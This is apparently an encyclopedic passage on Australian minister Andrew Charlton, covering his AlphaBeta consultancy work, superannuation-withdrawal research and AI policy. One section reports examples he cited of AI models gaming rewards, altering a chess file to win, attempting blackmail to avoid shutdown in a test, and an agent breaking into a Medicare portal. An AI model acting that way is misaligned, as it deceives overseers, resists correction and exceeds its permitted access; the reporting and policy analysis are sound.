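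AlphaBeta also forecast that 62 per cent of low-skilled workers would be happier in their jobs by 2030, but it counted anyone whose predicted satisfaction rose at all. Average satisfaction was 7.4 out of 10 for physical work and 7.8 for creative work, so moving two hours of a 35-hour week from physical to creative work would raise a worker's score by about 0.02.

The forecast has held up poorly. AlphaBeta expected output per hour to grow by about 1.4 per cent a year even without the extra automation, but it has grown far more slowly since 2015. AlphaBeta also classed writing software and writing commentary on industry trends as hard to automate, and language models now do both. Its point that machines take over parts of jobs more often than whole jobs was more useful, and did not depend on the trillion-dollar figure.

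Charlton was also discussing these questions with Jim Chalmers, a Labor MP who became Treasurer in 2022. The two regularly convened what Chalmers called a "thinkers' circle" on the biggest shifts in the economy. In a 2025 Guardian article, *Australia shouldn't fear the AI revolution*, Chalmers recalled that the circle led to *Changing Jobs*, the 2017 book on technology and work that he wrote with Mike Quigley, a former head of the national broadband company. Chalmers did not say which of the book's ideas, if any, were Charlton's.

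### Early withdrawals from retirement savings (2020)

Australian employers must pay part of each worker's earnings into a retirement account, called superannuation or "super", which the worker normally can't touch until at least their late fifties. In March 2020 the conservative government announced that people whose work had suffered in the pandemic could withdraw up to A$10,000 by June and another A$10,000 from July. Applicants assessed their own eligibility and did not have to provide evidence.

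The credit bureau illion collects about three months of a person's bank transactions when a lender, phone company or other client runs a credit check. AlphaBeta, by then part of Accenture, used these records to compare people's spending in the two weeks after a withdrawal with their spending in a normal fortnight.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 13,000 | 10,000 |
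| Average withdrawal | about A$8,000 | A$7,495 |
| Extra spending in two weeks | A$2,855 | A$3,618 |
| Share on non-essentials | 64% | 64% |
| Share on essentials | 22% | 24% |
| Share on debt repayments | 14% | 12% |
| Average spent on gambling | A$327 | A$284 |

Gambling accounted for A$327, which was 11 per cent of the extra spending but only about 4 per cent of the withdrawal. The New Daily (2020) wrongly reported the 11 per cent as a share of the money paid out, and Labor's Stephen Jones likewise said that one dollar in ten had gone on gambling. In the first two weeks, people spent 23 per cent of the withdrawal on non-essentials and left almost two-thirds unspent. The New Daily belongs to a company owned by super funds, which were losing the money that people withdrew.

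Charlton stressed that 40 per cent of people in the first round of early superannuation withdrawals had suffered no drop in income. In The New Daily's *Australians have misused early superannuation access, research claims* (2020), he put the share in the second round at more than half. These people may still have been eligible, because the rules also covered those who were already unemployed. Someone who earned A$500 a fortnight and lost all their shifts could get the government's flat wage subsidy of A$1,500, tripling their income, and still qualify for a withdrawal.

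Jane Hume, the assistant minister for superannuation, replied that the tax office had found about 99 per cent of applicants eligible after follow-up checks. She also reasonably asked whether food delivery and home-office furniture were non-essential in a lockdown. Her objection that 10,000 people were only 0.37 per cent of those who had withdrawn money was weaker, because a random sample of that size gives percentages accurate to about one point, however large the population. But illion's sample was not random. It consisted of people who had just had a credit check, who may be shorter of money than others.

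Later research mostly supported AlphaBeta on the spending. *A $100,000 marshmallow experiment* (Hamilton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used illion records for about 340,000 people in the first round and 410,000 in the second. It also compared people who withdrew money with people who did not, which removes the effect of changes that affected everyone, such as panic buying. Over eight weeks, people spent at least 43 cents of each dollar from the first withdrawal and 48 cents from the second, and gambling was the largest identifiable category. The extra spending in the first two weeks was about A$2,840, close to AlphaBeta's A$2,855, although AlphaBeta's figure included debt repayments.

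They found no sudden fall in wages around the time of withdrawal, which also fits AlphaBeta's account. But those who withdrew had been worse off for years, with lower wages and much smaller savings. Wang-Ly and Newell, in *What Australians did with their super when COVID struck*, found a similar pattern among Commonwealth Bank customers. Those who took money out had been about twice as likely as others to be behind on their credit cards or mortgages, and they owed less afterwards. Wang-Ly and Newell concluded that the scheme had given many people a lifeline.

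Many of those who withdrew retirement savings probably both needed the money and spent some of it badly. *Self control and early withdrawal from retirement accounts* (2026) found that problems with self-control explained withdrawals at least as well as lost income did. Hamilton and colleagues estimated that a 34-year-old who took out the full A$20,000 would retire with over A$120,000 less in today's money.

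MacroBusiness' *Early super release used legitimately by households to pay bills* (2021) reported official survey results in which most withdrawals went on legitimate needs, a more flattering picture than bank records gave. The surveys and bank records can both be accurate, because a person who pays the mortgage out of super has more of their wages left for restaurants.

### Commissioned research

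Hume also asked who had commissioned the illion analysis, and suggested sarcastically that "former Rudd staffer Andrew Charlton" might have done it out of kindness. Maddock (2020), in *War of words erupts over early super spending boom*, reported Jones's reply that the government had used the same consultants. Charlton's politics were a reason to check the figures, but could not show whether they were right. Hamilton and colleagues provided a better test when they got similar results from more of the same data. Commissioned research can establish facts if outsiders can get the data and repeat the work.

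Outsiders can't do that with a A$2.2 trillion scenario for 2030, though AlphaBeta published its assumptions, so readers can see how much the figure depends on them. A client can also influence a report without changing any figures, because it chooses the question. Google paid to find out what Australia could gain from automation. A trade union could have used the same two scenarios to report that automation might cost Australia A$1.2 trillion if displaced workers did not find other jobs. Readers also can't tell whether the client would have published a less welcome answer.

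### The sale and the Singapore business

Accenture, a global consulting and technology company, announced on 28 February 2020 that it had bought AlphaBeta for an undisclosed price. AlphaBeta had about 35 staff in Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. Charlton said he wanted to help clients carry out a strategy as well as design one.

Sources conflict over who owned the Singapore office, which had about 15 staff. Mergr's *Access Partnership Acquires AlphaBeta*, an entry in a database of company deals, lists Accenture as the seller in November 2021. This is almost certainly wrong, because Accenture's announcement of its own deal excluded the Singapore business and described it as "owned and managed separately". BigDATAwire carried the announcement in full as *Accenture Acquires Boutique Australian Consultancy AlphaBeta Advisors* (2020). Mergr's description of the Singapore company closely follows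 Accenture's description of the Australian one, so Mergr has probably confused the two.

Preqin's *AlphaBeta (SG) Pte. Ltd* names Thompson as founder and managing director of the Singapore company. The company had revenue of US$5.9 million in the year to June 2020. Access Partnership, a London-based technology policy consultancy, bought it in November 2021 and kept the AlphaBeta name at first. Access Partnership (2021) called Thompson a co-founder and did not mention Accenture. Neither buyer named the Singapore company's shareholders, so it is unclear whether Charlton ever had a stake in it.

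Charlton stayed with Accenture after the sale. In June 2021 it put him in charge of its sustainability services in Asia Pacific, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, which it calls growth markets, according to *Accenture names Andrew Charlton regional sustainability leader* (2021). His job was to expand its business advising companies there on climate and sustainability, and to include the subject in Accenture's other consulting. He entered Parliament less than a year later.

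## Member of Parliament and assistant minister

### Parramatta

Julie Owens had held Parramatta for Labor since 2004 and decided not to stand again in 2022. Local party members would normally have voted on her successor, but Labor's national executive, which runs the party between conferences, chose Charlton only weeks before the election.

Charlton lived across the city in Bellevue Hill, one of Sydney's richest suburbs. Several locals who had hoped to stand had South Asian backgrounds, as many Parramatta voters do. Labor had also recently put Kristina Keneally, a senator and former state premier, into Fowler, another western Sydney seat with many migrants. She took the place of Tu Le, a local lawyer whose parents were Vietnamese refugees. Critics complained that Labor relied on migrant voters but gave their seats to outsiders. Anthony Albanese, then leader of the opposition, defended Charlton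 on merit, citing his experience as an economist. That experience was a good reason to want him in Parliament, but it did not explain why local members couldn't weigh it themselves.

Australian voters rank the candidates, and officials transfer the votes of eliminated candidates to the voters' next choices until two candidates remain. Charlton won 54.57 per cent of the final two-candidate count, about one point more than Owens in 2019. Labor gained more than three and a half points nationally, so the row may have cost him some votes, though swings differ between seats for many reasons. In Fowler, which Labor had always held, Keneally lost to a local independent.

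Charlton spent his first two years on the backbench and finished his book on India during that time. In July 2024 Prime Minister Albanese made him Special Envoy for Cyber Security and Digital Resilience. Hackers had stolen the personal details of millions of customers from the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank in 2022. An envoy promotes and advises on a subject but has no department, and Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, kept the power to make decisions. Charlton held Parramatta in May 2025 with a much larger majority.

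### Two offices

Charlton took up his two present offices on 13 May 2025. As Cabinet Secretary he attends cabinet meetings and oversees its procedures, such as how ministers bring proposals and keep discussions confidential. The prime minister controls the agenda, and the cabinet ministers make the decisions. The post gives Charlton early knowledge of nearly everything the government is planning, but no policy of his own to run. Its previous holder, Mark Dreyfus, had a cabinet vote because he was also Attorney-General.

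As Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, Charlton works under Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science. Ayres sits in cabinet and is responsible for the department. Charlton can handle matters Ayres assigns him, give speeches and negotiate with companies, but he can't commit the government to a new law or regulator.

Many other ministers also share responsibility for AI policy. When the government published its consumer safety priorities for AI in July 2026, the Attorney-General's Department listed the Minister for Communications as the lead on a "digital duty of care", a legal duty on technology companies to prevent harm. The Attorney-General led on privacy, and the Minister for Employment led on safety at work. Charlton has been the government's most frequent speaker on how these policies fit together.

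### The argument from trust

Charlton made his case for AI rules most fully in mid-2026, in his *Speech to AFR AI Summit*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Few Australians trust AI.
2. Low trust slows the use of AI and the building of data centres.
3. Good safety rules raise trust.
4. Therefore safety rules help the AI industry grow.

He supported the first premise with a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Thirty per cent of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Thirty-six per cent were willing to trust AI, and 78 per cent were worried about bad outcomes. Fifty-five per cent had experienced a benefit from it, compared with 73 per cent worldwide.

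The second premise is harder to support, and some of the evidence against it comes from Charlton himself. In the same speech, he said that Australians had taken up smartphones, contactless payments and online banking faster than almost anyone. In his article *Australia's sliding doors moment on AI*, he called them "exceptional adopters" of Google, Facebook and Uber. Yet few of Facebook's users trusted it much. Similarly, about half of Australians in the KPMG survey said they used AI regularly, but only 36 per cent were willing to trust it.

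Low trust could still limit what people use AI for. Someone may let a chatbot draft an email but not read a scan of their lungs, which is the more valuable use. But the survey also found that only 24 per cent of Australians had any training in AI, compared with 39 per cent worldwide. People without training will probably get less from AI and trust it less. If lack of training is the main problem, courses would increase adoption more than safety rules would.

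Charlton has better evidence on data centres. He said that local opposition in the United States had blocked an estimated $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, and that politicians in at least eleven states had introduced bills in 2026 to pause or ban new ones. In the largest American electricity market, the typical family faced bills about $70 a month higher by 2028. He also described a couple in Georgia whose taps ran dry after construction of a data centre began next door, though Meta, the owner, denies responsibility. In Sydney, the council responsible for Lane Cove West was considering a moratorium.

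These people mostly object to power bills, water use and noise. Making data centres pay for their own electricity supply directly addresses their concern about bills, while testing an AI model for deception does not. The American experience therefore supports Charlton's data centre policy much more than it supports rules on the models themselves.

In March 2026 the government published expectations that developers would bring new renewable power, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, consult local people and avoid straining the water supply. Charlton said people had told him these were too tough and would scare off investment. He replied that they would make investment last. That is plausible if rival countries face similar opposition, because a company would gain little by going elsewhere. A country with cheap power and local people more willing to accept development could still undercut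 Australia.

### Building or renting

Charlton also wants Australia to own more of the AI it uses. In the sliding doors article, he complained that about 71 cents of every dollar spent on digital advertising in Australia went to Google or Meta, and warned that the same could happen with AI on a larger scale.

Charlton offered three scenarios and concluded that the difference between them was ownership. In one, a worker gets an AI tool, becomes more productive, and everyone gains. In another, the worker's firm builds the AI, and the worker may have to retrain. In the last, a foreign monopolist sells the AI to employers for slightly less than they pay in wages, so the worker loses the job and the profit goes abroad.

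Competition matters at least as much. Suppose a firm pays A$100,000 a year in wages for work that an AI system can do, and the system costs its supplier A$10,000 a year to run. A monopolist can charge A$95,000 and leave the firm A$5,000 better off. If two foreign suppliers compete, the price might fall to A$20,000 and the firm would keep A$80,000. An Australian monopolist would charge the firm as much as a foreign one, but more of the profit would stay in Australia. The worker could lose the job in all three cases.

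Charlton accepted that Australia can't afford to build the largest models and suggested concentrating on applications. His example was Harrison.ai, whose software helps doctors read medical images in more than 1,000 healthcare facilities. An Australian radiology network had been willing to use it before it was proven. He rejected protectionism but wanted Australian buyers to choose the local product when the choice was close. His request is modest but harder to apply than it sounds, because a company or official can call almost any choice close.

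### From "as little as possible" to new powers

In September 2025 Charlton said Australia would regulate AI "as much as necessary and as little as possible", as Panichi (2025) reported in *Our AI regulation will be light-touch, Australian minister tells tech companies*. The phrase doesn't specify how much regulation is necessary, but at the time the government seemed to think little was. Ed Husic, Ayres's predecessor, had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024. The government dropped them in the National AI Plan of December 2025 and chose to rely mainly on existing laws, with new ones for particular harms.

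Shortly before the plan came out, the government announced the AI Safety Institute. Charlton said it would "help identify future risks", according to The Queenslander's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. The AI researcher Toby Walsh welcomed the institute but thought the government also needed dedicated AI legislation. He later said the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice. Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* put the institute's cost at A$30 million. It also reported that the government had spent A$188,000 choosing 12 nominees for a permanent AI advisory board, then scrapped the board in August 2025.

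Charlton explained the reasoning for the plan on 5 May 2026, in the speech *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*. The government had considered a central AI authority and decided it would duplicate existing regulators. "Our approach is not to create an AI regulator", he said. Each existing regulator would treat AI as part of its job. The AISI would spot new risks, clarify which agency was responsible for each, and give that agency technical help.

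This works well when AI is part of a familiar product. If a hospital buys an AI system that misses tumours, the medicines and devices regulator already has the staff and powers to deal with it. A new AI authority would have to learn medicine first. The scheme works less well when the danger comes from a general-purpose model before anyone has put it into a product, because no existing agency is an obvious fit.

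Charlton was responding that day to a report by the Tech Policy Design Institute, a think tank. The report had found that regulation could unlock adoption, according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). This finding supports the third premise of his trust argument more directly than the KPMG figures do, although research on attitudes can't show how many people would change their behaviour.

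In his AFR speech, Charlton announced that the AISI was operational. The institute tests models, helps regulators and works with similar bodies abroad, and it had signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May. In an early project, it is working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study what goes wrong when many AI agents deal with each other. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One company's agent might pass a false instruction to another's, which acts on it and passes it on, and nobody can see the whole chain. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads another project on how people can check the work of very capable systems.

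### Systems that cheat and deceive

In his most worried speech, *AI Safety Forum*, on 7 July 2026, Charlton separated everyday harms, such as an automated welfare decision that nobody can explain, from "frontier" risks, which come from the most advanced models. He put the most stress on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

He gave three examples. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets, because this scored more than finishing the race. In 2025 researchers told a model to beat a strong chess program, and when the model was losing, it altered the file that stored the positions of the pieces. In the third, an AI company gave a model control of a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair,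 and in 96 per cent of trials the model attempted blackmail.

The boat and the chess player exploited gaps in what people had asked for. The blackmail test gives more evidence of what a model might do to avoid being switched off, but its designers had deliberately left the model few other options. Charlton acknowledged that the test was an engineered simulation and that nobody had seen such blackmail in the real world. He took comfort that researchers were finding these behaviours in testing first. But an OpenAI agent had already broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. The government did not know this when Charlton spoke, because OpenAI did not report it until September.

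Charlton still wanted to work through existing agencies, but now with "new powers and tougher enforcement". He also said that aircraft need a certificate before they fly and that unaligned AI should not enter critical infrastructure. In Australia a specialist aviation regulator issues those certificates, so his comparison supports creating an AI regulator more than it supports relying on existing agencies.

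Kate Chaney, an independent MP, thought the government was moving too slowly and had taken "a hands-off approach". According to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary on her website, Walsh agreed that existing laws would not be enough. Neither insisted on a single AI Act. They disagreed with Charlton about how soon and how much the government should legislate, and he had already moved towards their position.

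### The July framework

On 15 July Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with legislation due in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* described this as a significant change of direction. The March expectations would become law, and large data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. AI companies would not be allowed to train models on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control.

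Albanese, in *AI in Australia's interests*, said that the government had until then responded "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the design of the standards and told it to work closely with Ayres and Charlton. This gave Charlton a recognised part in work that was centred in the prime minister's department. In the joint media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Charlton called for a "clear and enforceable social licence for AI". Here the term meant legal conditions on companies that wanted to build in Australia, although it normally means public acceptance, which no court can enforce.

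Researchers at ADM+S, a university centre that studies automated decision-making, said the standards and the new office were a good starting point but wanted much more on risks such as deepfakes and unsafe health apps. The consumer safety priorities followed a week later. Fraser (2026), a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, wrote that they were mostly old initiatives the government had neglected for months or years. The duty of care and privacy reform were indeed old promises, and neither dealt with the frontier risks in Charlton's speech.

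### A regulator for frontier companies

The Medicare breach exposed no personal data, and Albanese called its direct effects minor. But OpenAI had taken about three months to tell the government. Albanese ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November 2026 he accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies.

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies will have to let independent evaluators test their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. The AISI will do the testing, and the new regulator will enforce the rules and impose penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company could be guilty if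 it developed a model that did something harmful and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm.

Albanese presented the plan with Burke and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Charlton probably worked on it, since the regulator is part of the standards he was helping to design, but it is unclear what he contributed or whether he argued for it.

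The announcement contradicts what he said in May about not creating an AI regulator, though it is more consistent with his reasons. He had objected to a central authority that would duplicate the work of existing regulators, and none of them checks how OpenAI tests or secures its models. The medicines regulator will still deal with the faulty cancer scanner. But in May he also presented the existing agencies, with the AISI's help, as enough to cover the risks, and the government has now decided that they are not.

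The size of the penalties is undecided. Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert quoted in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), suggested that the planned digital duty of care, which would allow fines of up to A$109.2 million, could be a benchmark. For a company with annual global revenue of A$50 billion, that is about 0.2 per cent of revenue. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent, or A$2 billion for the same company. Shen warned that AI companies could abandon a market as small as Australia more easily than Europe if they thought the risk too high.

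The government also has to define a "frontier" company and find people who can test its models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan. The AISI had a budget of about A$30 million and had been open for only a few months when the government gave it the job.
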